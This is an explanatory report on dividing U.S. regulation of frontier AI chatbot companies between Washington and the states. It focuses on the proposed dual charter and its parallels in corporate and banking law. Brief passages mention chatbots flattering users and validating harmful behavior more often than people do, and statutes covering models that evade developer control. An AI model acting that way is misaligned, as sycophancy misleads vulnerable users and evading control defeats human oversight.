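# Dual charters and other ways to divide the regulation of consumer-facing frontier AI companies between Washington and the states

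## Who regulates frontier AI companies in the United States now

In the United States, both the federal government and the states can regulate the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models and sell them to the public. Congress has passed no general law on the subject, but several states have. As of December 2026, most of the binding requirements on these companies come from those state laws and from older rules on consumer protection and injury. Several proposals would divide regulation more deliberately. Under a dual charter, a company could choose to take a charter from either the federal government or a state. A charter is a voluntary authorization that brings set rules and some legal protection. Other plans would assign each level of government its own subjects, or have Congress set a national minimum and let states demand more.

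### Frontier developers and the public

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the best known. State statutes define frontier models by the computing power used to train them. New York's frontier law sets the threshold at more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations, including those used for later fine-tuning (New York State Senate, 2026). California and Illinois use the same number, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). All three states place heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the preceding year.

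These statutes aim mainly at catastrophic risk. They define it narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

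A frontier developer can sell its models to businesses that build products on them. It is consumer-facing when it offers a chatbot directly to the public, including children, and it can then face claims that the chatbot harmed an individual user. Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT. His parents sued the company, alleging that the chatbot had given him information about suicide methods, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). Whatever the court decides, one death of this kind does not meet the definition of catastrophic risk, so a developer could comply with every frontier statute in the country without addressing it.

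Legislators have paid particular attention to companion chatbots, which can maintain a social relationship with a user over many conversations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a chatbot bill, *SB 1119* (2026), attributes part of the danger to developers tuning models on human feedback, which tends to make them flatter and agree with users. The committee cited research by Stanford computer scientists in which AI answers validated deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior by users 49 percent more often, on average, than answers from people did. Users also came to trust the agreeable systems more, so this harmful tendency helps developers sell them.

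### How federal law displaces state law

When Congress and a state legislate on the same subject, the Constitution makes valid federal law prevail over state law. Lawyers call this preemption and distinguish three forms of it.

- Express preemption: Congress writes the displacement into a statute. In 1978 it barred states from making rules on airline "rates, routes, or services."
- Field preemption: federal regulation of a subject is so complete that courts infer no room for the states. Control of the nation's airspace, where a federal agency has run a uniform and exclusive system since 1958, is the usual illustration.
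- Conflict preemption: a state rule gives way because nobody could obey both it and federal law, or because it obstructs what Congress set out to do. A state could not enforce a warning label that a federal statute forbids.

The two aviation examples come from *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a history of how Congress has handled earlier technologies. The paper finds that Congress seldom preempts a whole policy area and usually replaces the state rules it removes with a federal rule. Congress has a constitutional reason to replace them, because the Supreme Court has held that it may not simply forbid states to legislate in a field. It must also create a federal scheme that regulates the conduct of private actors.

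Field and conflict preemption are both implied, so a court can find them even where Congress never mentioned state law. It is debatable how little federal activity would be enough. The Future of AI Innovation Act, a Senate bill, would direct a federal center to help agencies develop voluntary best practices. Andy Jung, a lawyer at the advocacy group TechFreedom, wrote in a June 2026 commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation that the bill could let federal agencies occupy the whole field of AI regulation. That reading seems optimistic, because voluntary practices bind nobody and the Supreme Court's rule requires a binding scheme.

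Congress also decides how much room to leave the states. A federal floor, such as the minimum wage, is a standard that states may exceed but not undercut, and many states set a higher wage. A federal ceiling is a standard that states may not exceed. Congress let states enforce federal nutrition labeling rules, for example, but not change them. In a mixed arrangement, Congress overrode state rules on vehicle emissions in 1967 but allowed California alone to apply for a waiver. Carmakers came to accept two standards, though they resisted having more.

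### The state laws on frontier models

California acted first with SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, which has applied since January 1, 2026. It requires each large frontier developer to write, implement and publish a frontier AI framework that sets out how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must also publish a transparency report describing each new model and its intended uses, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

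New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed a negotiated amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act imposes much the same duties as SB 53 and gives developers 72 hours to notify a new office in the state's financial regulator of a critical safety incident, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model.

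Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as the first American law to require independent safety audits of frontier developers. Large developers must register from January 2027, and the framework and the annual audit become mandatory in 2028.

All three laws leave the developer to write its own safety plan and then hold it to that plan. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and failing to follow the plan counts as a violation. The New York statute sets no level of risk above which a company must hold a model back. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found that the most demanding state bills failed while those close to existing industry practice became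 law. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and signed SB 53 a year later.

Where a company is based makes little difference. New York's act covers any frontier model that is developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, so it applies to a San Francisco company with a nationwide chatbot. Each of the three state laws lets a company meet some of its requirements by complying with an equivalent federal standard, once state officials have designated one. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a federal regime qualifies only if it includes independent audits.

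### Chatbot law and the general law behind it

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) separately governs the consumer product. It applies to operators of companion chatbots, meaning anyone who makes one available to a user in the state, whether or not they trained the model. The definition of a companion chatbot depends on whether a system is "capable of meeting a user's social needs," so a general assistant may qualify even if its maker never markets it as a companion. The law excludes bots used only for customer service or technical help.

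For users of every age, the operator must maintain and publish a protocol that prevents the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content and refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. It must also tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person could think otherwise. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

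SB 243 also lets anyone who suffers injury in fact from a violation sue for an injunction, attorney's fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. A family that believes a chatbot harmed its child can sue without first persuading an official to act. The New York and Illinois frontier laws expressly create no private right to sue and leave enforcement to the state.

In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, which will soon replace the three duties toward minors with a much longer list. OpenAI publicly supported the bill, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Under the new law, operators that admit children must assess risks before releasing a new chatbot, limit children to two hours of use a day by default, and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from simulating romantic interest in a child or encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support.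 Public prosecutors can seek up to $15,000 per affected child for an intentional violation. A child, or a parent on the child's behalf, can recover actual damages but is no longer guaranteed a $1,000 minimum, and emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious emotional distress.

Adam's Law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of its requirements start only on July 1, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. The enacted text, as reproduced in GovBuddy's bill tracker entry *SB 1119* (2026), deletes the old duties toward known minors without giving the deletion a later date. Read literally, this leaves California with neither the old duties nor most of the new ones for six months. The suicide protocol, which covers both adults and children, stays in force throughout.

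AI companies are also subject to laws much older than chatbots. Tort law lets people claim damages from a company whose negligence or defective product harmed them. State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce consumer protection statutes, which forbid unfair and deceptive business practices. Officials have begun to apply ideas from consumer law to the outputs of AI models. In a letter that the California committee quoted, 42 state attorneys general told major developers that flattering and delusional outputs are "dark patterns," a term for designs that undermine a user's ability to choose freely.

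Since January 2026, a company facing a civil suit in California cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the law firm Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026*. The plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case. The newer statutes do not replace this older law, since SB 243, Adam's Law and the RAISE Act each provide that their duties add to those under other law. A frontier developer with a popular chatbot can therefore owe disclosures to a state agency and face both a penalty claim by an attorney general and a damages suit by a user, all over the same product.

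### Federal action without a statute

Supporters of a single national standard first tried to block state AI laws before Congress had written anything to replace them. In mid-2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, sought to add a ten-year moratorium on such laws to the budget bill. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1.

On December 11, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and make states with such laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband program. It also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws, and the Federal Trade Commission to explain how far federal law on deception displaces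 state rules.

By Jung's account, only the Justice Department met its deadline, forming the task force on January 9, 2026. As of June 22, Commerce had published neither its evaluation nor its funding notice. The communications commission's ninety-day period begins with that evaluation, so it had not started either. The FTC voted 2 to 0 on July 1 to seek comment on a proposed statement. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the proposal rests on conflict preemption, under which federal law would displace an act such as Colorado's to the extent that the act conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme.

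The task force's first case concerned that same Colorado act, a 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as those about housing and employment. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court halted enforcement within days. Under this pressure, the state replaced the act in May with a lighter law based on notice to consumers. The court did not rule on whether federal law overrides state AI law, so the case gives other states little guidance on how their own laws would fare.

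The two camps agree more about the limits of executive power than their rhetoric suggests. Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group that has opposed all of these moves, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Jung, who favors federal oversight, also wrote that only Congress can preempt state laws broadly. The administration moved toward that view on March 20, 2026, when the White House published a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. In it, the White House asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" and to adopt a minimally burdensome national standard. The framework is a set of recommendations and does not bind developers or states.

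The federal government has become more involved with the models themselves through voluntary agreements. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and the White House briefly considered requiring review before release. The order that Trump signed in June made the review voluntary. According to CSIS, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, evaluate models before release. The government also has compulsory powers for national security. On June 12 it used export controls to block non-U.S. citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. Those controls restrict foreign access to a model but do not help an American user whom a chatbot has harmed.

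The midterm elections of November 2026 changed who will write any federal statute. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a Senate majority of 56 to 44. The new Congress takes office in January 2027. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, is already being revised to preempt only weaker state laws. Democrats would still need Republican support to pass it, because ending debate in the Senate normally takes 60 votes, and overriding a veto by Trump, whose term runs until January 2029, would take two-thirds of both chambers.

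The same election strengthened the states' position. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress.

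## The dual-charter proposal

The dual-charter idea for AI dates from August 2025, a month after the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill. Hodges and Cochrane (2025), in *A Federalist Approach to AI Policy*, suggested that Congress let both the federal government and the states charter companies that offer frontier AI to consumers. Wesley Hodges was then acting director of the Center for Technology and the Human Person at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and Daniel Cochrane was a senior research associate there. Their article, a short opinion piece that first ran in the magazine Compact, has only five paragraphs on charters, which outline the system but leave out most of the legal design.

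### How a charter would work

Congress would have to pass a statute first, because no state can excuse a company from another state's laws. The statute would authorize the federal government and the states to act as grantors, which issue charters and set their conditions. Developers could apply, and so could deployers, the companies that offer products built on a developer's models. A company that chose not to apply would continue to comply with the law of each state where it does business.

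A charter could cover a single product or a whole model. If it covered only ChatGPT, another company's tutoring app would remain under ordinary state law, even if the app ran on the same OpenAI model. A charter for the model might protect both. Hodges and Cochrane also suggest charters with narrower purposes, such as making it easier to bring open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, to market, or relieving start-ups of some regulation and liability.

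To keep its protection, a company would have to meet the grantor's criteria on six subjects:

- transparency
- child safety
- content remuneration, which presumably means paying people whose work the company uses to train its models
- data stewardship, or how the company handles the data it holds
- mitigation of ideological bias
- alignment with user values

Each grantor would set its own standards. One state might require strict age checks and ask little about training data, while another did the reverse. Hodges and Cochrane want governments to compete this way, as states already do for incorporations, and expect the resulting rules to adapt more easily as models change.

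In return, the company would receive "some degree of civil liability protection," and other states could no longer impose conflicting or stricter rules on the subjects its charter covers. In the article's example, if xAI chartered its Grok model in Texas, California could not add to the Texas rules on those subjects. States would remain free to legislate, as Hodges and Cochrane write, but a state's new law on a covered subject would not bind a company chartered by another government.

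Finally, Congress would set minimum protections for the whole country, so that governments could not attract companies by abandoning standards altogether.

### A compromise between two groups of conservatives

Hodges and Cochrane were writing for a conservative movement that had just split over AI. The tech right, as they call it, had supported the moratorium because it expected Democratic states such as California to hold back the industry. Pro-family conservatives had helped defeat the moratorium because they wanted states to be able to protect children. Hodges and Cochrane ask the two groups to work together.

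Cochrane (2025), in *Federal AI Power Grab Could End State Protections for Kids and Workers*, had made the pro-family case against the moratorium in June, while the Senate was still considering it. The House version covered "automated decision systems" as well as AI models. Cochrane thought this definition could include TikTok and Instagram feeds, which would threaten laws in at least 12 states that require parental consent or age verification for minors on social media. He also feared the moratorium could block Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI clones of their voices, and a Utah law that requires companies to tell consumers when they are dealing with an AI.

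The moratorium failed even after its supporters narrowed it to try to save it. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, they cut its length from ten years to five, exempted laws that apply to everyone, and tied it to new federal broadband money. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, reads the vote as a clear rejection of the federal effort. Hodges and Cochrane drew the narrower lesson that the measure had been too broad and too long, which left room for a more limited restraint on the states.

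Cochrane wanted such a restraint. In his June article he complained that California and Colorado were imposing "European-style" rules that hurt small companies and open-source developers most, and asked Congress for narrow limits on bills modeled on theirs. But it was difficult to restrain California without also restraining Tennessee. The White House had faced the same problem in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which suggested withholding money from states that regulated AI too heavily. Hodges and Cochrane objected that the plan did not specify how the administration would identify those states. With charters, Congress would not have to identify them, because every state law would remain in place and each company would choose whether to leave the ordinary system.

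This compromise may give the pro-family side less than it seems to. Child safety and content remuneration are among the six conditions, so a charter could cover both. A developer with a charter from a permissive state might then avoid the laws of Utah and Tennessee, which Cochrane had defended two months earlier, as easily as those of California, unless the federal minimum prevented it.

### What an AI charter is and is not

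Hodges and Cochrane's AI charter is voluntary and issued by a government. The word "charter" already has other meanings in business law and the AI industry, and one recent plan uses it for a very different system.

Hodges and Cochrane compare an AI charter to incorporation. A corporation legally exists because a state charters it, and that state's law governs its internal affairs, such as relations between directors and shareholders. A Delaware corporation that sells a chatbot in California must still obey California's consumer law. An AI charter, by contrast, would govern a developer's dealings with the public, which incorporation leaves to other states. It would not create the company, so a developer could be incorporated in Delaware and hold its AI charter from Ohio.

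Hodges and Cochrane do not mention banks, but the choice they propose between a federal and a state grantor resembles banking more than corporate law, where ordinary companies incorporate under state law. Verret (2021) notes that people often describe American banking as a "dual" system, in which state and federal regulators compete to charter and regulate institutions. Unlike a bank, which must hold a charter from one government or the other, an AI developer could operate without one.

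Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, proposed a mandatory license for AI companies in October 2026 and called it a charter. Every AI company would need one to do business in the country, and the charter's terms would not replace existing federal, state or local law, according to the Office of Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, while smaller ones would apply to a new federal authority. It also reports that all companies would have to seek approval again every ten years, and that high-risk systems would have to pass tests in government facilities before release.

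Jayapal's charter would also bar a company from owning both AI infrastructure and AI systems. Saxena (2026) reports in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* that Jayapal, asked on December 1 whether Amazon Web Services would have to give up one of the two, said it would. Her plan would let states adopt stricter protections than the federal ones, whereas under Hodges and Cochrane's plan a company takes a charter largely to be free of stricter protections elsewhere. Jayapal's plan is still a framework, not an introduced bill, and it does not define "AI company."

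Licensing has also had industry support. In 2023, OpenAI called for powerful models to be licensed, according to CSIS. In June 2026, besides restricting Anthropic's models, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls the result a de facto licensing scheme. Hodges and Cochrane wrote before these events and do not discuss whether a state charter would protect a company from such a federal order. It probably would not unless Congress provided for it, because a state cannot override federal law.

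A regulatory sandbox suspends existing rules so that a company can try out a product. Senator Cruz proposed one in September 2025 in the SANDBOX Act. According to the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank critical of the plan, the bill would allow the suspension of any federal rules that AI companies identify as obstacles to their work. A charter holder, by contrast, would exchange one set of rules, mostly state rules, for another.

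Companies also publish charters of their own. OpenAI has had a statement of principles called the OpenAI Charter since 2018. The company wrote it and can change it. No government granted it or attached legal protection to it.

Two earlier proposals each contain about half of the dual charter. *A Choice-of-Law Alternative to Federal Preemption of State Privacy Law* (Harper and Manne, 2024) proposes that Congress require states to honor contracts that select one state's privacy law. A national company could then follow a single state's law everywhere by naming it in its contract with consumers, and no government would have to examine the company or approve its choice. Harper and Manne expected states to compete over their statutes and businesses over their privacy practices.

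The other half is legal protection in exchange for good conduct. Ball (2025) proposed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that government authorize and oversee private bodies to certify frontier developers that opt in. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of a model. This proposal is more precise than anything Hodges and Cochrane offer on liability, and it involves no choice among states. Their article appeared four months later and mentions neither proposal.

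### What the proposal leaves open

Hodges and Cochrane limit a charter's effect to the "specific issues" it covers, but they do not explain how to decide which issues those are. The six conditions are the obvious candidates, but they do not include catastrophic risk. None of the state frontier laws had taken effect when the article appeared, but if Congress adopted the proposal today, New York and a company chartered by another state could disagree about whether the company must still report safety incidents under the RAISE Act. The company could argue that reporting is a matter of transparency, which its charter covers, and New York could answer that the duty exists to prevent disasters, which the charter does not address. Congress would need to write a closed list of subjects or authorize some body to settle such disputes.

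Some of the conditions would also be hard to apply. A chatbot that aligns itself with a user's values may simply agree with the user, a tendency that worried the California committee behind Adam's Law. If the user is a child, a grantor would have to decide whether the parents' values count instead. A condition on ideological bias would require a government to judge the political slant of a model's answers, and a company could challenge that under the First Amendment.

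It is unclear who the charters are for. Hodges and Cochrane present them as a system for consumer-facing frontier companies, but they also hope to help start-ups and open-source projects, few of which could afford to train a model above the 10^26 threshold. Open-source developers cannot control what others do with a model once they release it, so they could hardly promise a grantor that every modified copy will be safe for children. Because developers and deployers could both hold charters, a single chatbot might be subject to two governments' rules.

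Hodges and Cochrane do not name a supervisor. A government that grants charters would need staff or outside auditors who can test a frontier model, and many states have neither. Jayapal's framework is much more specific. It includes quarterly safety certifications that executives sign under penalty of perjury, and federal inspectors can order an emergency shutdown. The dual-charter article also gives no role to officials in the states whose rules a charter displaces. If a chatbot with an Ohio charter harmed teenagers in Utah, Utah's attorney general might only be able to ask Ohio to act.

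The liability protection would last only as long as a company met the grantor's criteria, which implies that a grantor could withdraw it. Hodges and Cochrane describe no procedure for withdrawal, and they do not address whether people harmed before it could then sue or whether the company could immediately take a new charter from another government. Revocation would be a mild penalty, because a company that lost a dual charter would return to ordinary state law, like a competitor that had never applied. Under Jayapal's plan, a company that lost its charter would have to close, which Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* likens to a corporate death penalty.

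"Some degree" of liability protection could mean a cap on damages, a presumption that the company acted reasonably, or immunity from whole classes of lawsuit. The choice could determine whether a family such as the Raines has a case. It is also unclear whether the protection would apply to penalties sought by a state attorney general or only to private lawsuits.

Hodges and Cochrane do not say what the federal minimum would contain, which is their largest omission because the safety of the whole design depends on it. A minimum that required only a crisis-line referral for suicidal users would let grantors compete over almost everything else. One as detailed as Adam's Law would leave grantors little to vary on child safety and give companies less reason to seek a charter. Congress would have to agree on the contents. If it authorized charters first and put off the minimum, companies would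 gain their protection while the public went without the safeguard meant to accompany it.

### The proposal since 2025

As of December 2026, there appears to be no bill based on the dual charter, no expanded version by either author, and no published criticism. The Heritage Foundation's *Daniel Cochrane* page still lists the article first among his commentary, but describes him as a former staff member. Hodges's center has a new director, Bret Swanson. In June, Swanson and Richards (2026) set out an AI agenda for Heritage in *Technology and the Human Person* without mentioning charters. They are grateful that American federalism distributes power, but warn that a patchwork of ill-considered state laws would bring the country's competitive edge "to a halt." Their view is closer to the tech right's than the one in Cochrane's article of the year before.

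The dispute the charter was meant to settle has continued without it. In early 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah and a former Google employee, proposed a bill to make technology companies more open about how they protect consumers. He told NPR that the bill died without a vote after the White House sent a one-line memo calling it unfixable (*Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI*, 2026). A White House official replied that the administration had never told a state it could not protect children. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, also dislikes a patchwork of state rules but wants states to remain free to legislate until Congress acts.

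National conservative groups remain just as divided, and they are asking Congress for other things. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) calls for temporary preemption of certain state AI laws while Congress develops a national framework. Stone's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability, Section 230* describes a Senate discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, that would instead impose a duty of care on developers and let states go further. Neither proposal would have companies choose their regulator.

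Some conservatives also doubt that there is much of a patchwork. Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth* cites an Institute for Family Studies count of 276 AI-related laws that states enacted from 2023 through 2025. Only 33 of them regulate how private businesses develop or use AI. The count leaves out 2026 laws, including the Illinois frontier act and Adam's Law, and a frontier developer with a popular chatbot is subject to more of these rules than most companies. But a charter is worth having only if ordinary state law is a heavy burden, and on these figures many of the smaller companies that Hodges and Cochrane hoped to help would have had little reason to apply.

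## When a charter's rules follow a company across state lines

A charter would free a developer from other states' laws only if those states had to accept it. The dual-charter proposal therefore depends on a home-state rule, under which the law of the state that chartered a company governs it wherever it operates. American law already has two such rules. One covers corporations' internal affairs, and Hodges and Cochrane base their case on it. The other covers the interest that banks charge, and it is a closer match because it governs how a company may treat its customers.

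### What Delaware law governs

The internal affairs doctrine leaves a corporation's internal business to one state, normally the one that incorporated it. That state's law determines, for example, how many votes a merger needs or when directors have breached their duties. The Supreme Court explained in Edgar v. MITE Corp. (1982) that a corporation could otherwise face conflicting demands. A board cannot require a simple majority for shareholders in Ohio and two-thirds for those in Texas when all of them are voting on the same merger.

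The internal affairs doctrine does not govern a company's obligations to outsiders. In a 1983 case about a Cuban state bank, the Supreme Court noted that different principles apply when the rights of third parties are at stake. Hodges and Cochrane acknowledge this limit, writing that Delaware law controls only "certain internal affairs." An AI charter would reach well beyond those affairs.

The reason for the doctrine also fits some AI rules better than others. A chatbot can remind a teenager in California to take a break without reminding one in Texas. Training is harder to divide, because a developer usually trains one model for the whole country. An article from the Civitas Institute, which opposes broad state control of AI development, compares differing state rules on training to making a car switch engines at every border. Most of the proposed charter conditions, including child safety,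 can apply to the finished product, where a company can vary its conduct by state, though doing so costs money. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, published by a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, argues that start-ups and open-source developers cannot easily wall off their products from individual states.

States follow the doctrine mostly by custom, and they do not always agree on its reach. California applies some of its own shareholder protections to certain companies that are incorporated elsewhere but have most of their business and shareholders in California. In VantagePoint v. Examen (2005), the Delaware Supreme Court refused to apply that California law to a Delaware company, and so denied a group of preferred shareholders a separate vote on a merger. Since California contests Delaware's authority over shareholder votes, it is unlikely to defer voluntarily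 to Texas on child safety.

### Users do not choose the charter

Shareholders have some say in which state's law protects them. They can check where a company is incorporated before they invest, vote on a proposed move to another state, and sell their shares if they dislike the result. If a state's law treats investors badly, companies incorporated there may have to pay more for capital, so the people who chose the state bear part of the cost.

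Chatbot users would have no vote on where xAI got its charter, and Californians could not vote out the Texas officials who wrote its terms. Bystanders would have even less choice, because someone defrauded by a criminal using a chatbot might never have heard of the product.

One reply is that users choose the product, so a parent who distrusted Texas's standards could pick a chatbot chartered by another state. But parents would need to know who had chartered each chatbot and on what terms, and this would not help bystanders or children who choose for themselves.

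A better reply is that Texans may already use a chatbot shaped by California legislators for whom they cannot vote, because a national company may build its product to satisfy the strictest state. The Civitas article makes this complaint, warning that if California regulates badly, the rest of the country loses innovations. Under a dual charter, Congress, which both Texans and Californians elect, would have authorized the arrangement and set the minimum protections.

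This is a reasonable answer if the federal minimum is strong. If it is weak, Californians have only traded one unrepresentative arrangement for another. A piece in the law and security publication Lawfare recalls Justice Louis Brandeis's hope that states would experiment without putting the rest of the country at risk, and warns that carelessly designed AI laws can affect nonresidents. A home-state rule would make such effects routine. The two kinds of spillover also differ, because California's caution does not stop xAI from offering Texans a version without the extra safeguards, while a Texas charter would remove a protection that California's legislature had enacted, and the legislature could not restore it.

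### How banks came to export interest rates

In February 1969 Fred Fisher, who lived in Iowa, received an unsolicited credit card from the First National Bank of Omaha, in Nebraska. He used it, then found that the bank charged more interest than Iowa allowed. He sued the Omaha bank and another in Chicago, as Vanatta's *Citibank, Credit Cards, and the Local Politics of National Consumer Finance, 1968–1991* (2015) recounts. The federal court in Iowa dismissed both cases because he had brought them in the wrong place. He had to sue again in the banks' home states, where he lost both cases and both appeals.

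The Omaha bank also sought customers in Minnesota, which capped interest on card balances at 12 percent a year. Nebraska allowed 18 percent on balances below $1,000. Minnesota banks could make up some of the difference with an annual fee, but when the Marquette National Bank of Minneapolis introduced a $10 fee, it lost 40 percent of its cardholders. Marquette sued to stop the Omaha bank from soliciting Minnesotans until it complied with the Minnesota cap.

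In *Marquette Nat. Bank v. First of Omaha Corp* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled that an Omaha bank could charge its Minnesota credit card customers the interest rate Nebraska allowed. The National Bank Act of 1864 lets a federally chartered bank charge the rate allowed by the state where it is "located." Minnesota argued that a bank that systematically solicits Minnesotans is located in Minnesota for the purpose of this rule. The Court held that the bank was located in Nebraska, the state named in its charter. It noted that the bank assessed applicants, issued cards and received payments in Omaha, and that Minnesotans had always been free to travel to Nebraska for a loan. It also reasoned that if location depended on where customers used their cards, a bank could never be certain which state's limit applied. The justices accepted that exporting rates might weaken state usury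 laws, which cap interest, but left that problem to Congress.

Federal law let the Nebraska bank charge customers in Minneapolis the interest rate that Nebraska allowed. Nebraska's law would not have applied there by itself. A dual charter would need the same legal mechanism, a federal law that applies the chartering state's rules in other states.

States soon took advantage of *Marquette*. South Dakota abolished its limits on consumer interest in February 1980, and a month later it let out-of-state banking companies open a bank there. Citibank, whose borrowing costs were rising while New York capped the interest it could charge, moved its card business to Sioux Falls in 1981. Delaware passed a similar law that year. The Chicago Fed's *Small States Teach a Big Banking Lesson* (1988) reports that the two states accounted for half of the $72.4 billion increase in American banks' credit card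 lending from 1980 to 1987.

Both states at first required the new banks to operate in a way that would not attract local customers. They wanted the jobs and taxes, while almost all borrowers would live elsewhere. Income taxes paid by banks in Delaware rose from $2.4 million to $39.5 million in seven years. Some states loosened their interest limits to keep their own banks. Illinois removed its ceiling on card interest in 1981, and Iowa did so for bank cards in 1984, after a major bank there indicated that it might move its card business. Michigan kept its limit, and several of its large banks set up card operations in other states.

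The home-state rule also came to cover charges not ordinarily called interest, such as late fees. Barbara Smiley, a Californian with a Citibank card, sued over late fees that South Dakota allowed but that she argued California prohibited. The federal bank regulator had defined "interest" to include such fees, and in Smiley v. Citibank (1996) the Supreme Court deferred to that definition. The rule may expand further, as the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) proposed in September 2026 to give state banks broader protection from the laws of other states where they do business, even states where they have no branch, according to the National Law Review's *Merchants File Separate Lawsuits Challenging OCC and NCUA Actions* (2026).

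Interest rates are still an easier subject for a home-state rule than AI safety. A borrower can compare a rate of 18 percent with one of 12 percent, but parents cannot easily compare how two chatbots respond to a distressed child.

### Colorado's attempt to opt out

*Marquette* applied only to federally chartered banks. In 1980 Congress gave state-chartered banks the same power to export rates, so that they could compete with them, but let states opt out for loans "made in" their territory. Colorado opted out in 2023 and announced that it would enforce its rate limits against out-of-state banks that lend to Coloradans.

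The banks sued, arguing that a loan is made only where the bank is, as the Congressional Research Service's *En Banc Tenth Circuit to Consider Scope of DIDMCA Opt-Out Provision* (2026) explains. On that reading, Colorado's choice affects only banks in Colorado, so a Utah bank can charge Coloradans whatever Utah allows. Colorado argues that a loan is made in the state if either the bank or the borrower is there.

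A federal judge sided with the banks in June 2024 and blocked enforcement against their members. An appeals panel reversed him 2–1 in November 2025. In April 2026 the full Tenth Circuit vacated that decision, which left the block in place, and agreed to hear the case itself. At the hearing on August 18, Judge Joel Carson asked about a Coloradan on vacation in Santa Fe who signs electronic loan papers from a Wyoming bank. Colorado's lawyer answered that the loan is made in Santa Fe, and Carson asked how a bank is supposed to know that.

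Colorado Politics' *10th Circuit sympathetic to Colorado consumer protection law governing interest rates* (2026) described the court as leaning toward the state, while Berry (2026), in *Judges seem poised to side with banks on state rate caps*, thought the same hearing favored the banks. Konieczny (2026), in *'Encouraging' Signs By 10th Circ. In Opt-Out Suit, Banks Say*, reported that the banks' side was still hopeful in October. The court appears not to have ruled as of early December.

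Oregon opted out in 2026 and has had more success so far. On December 3, Judge Ann Aiken declined to block most of the state's 36 percent cap on loan interest while a similar lawsuit continues (Megaw 2026, *Judge Lets Oregon Keep Enforcing Its 36% Loan Interest Cap*). She found serious legal questions about federal banking law, so her ruling does not settle where a loan is made. She did block one clause, which applied the cap even when an Oregonian had traveled to another state to negotiate and sign the loan, if the payments came through an Oregon bank account.

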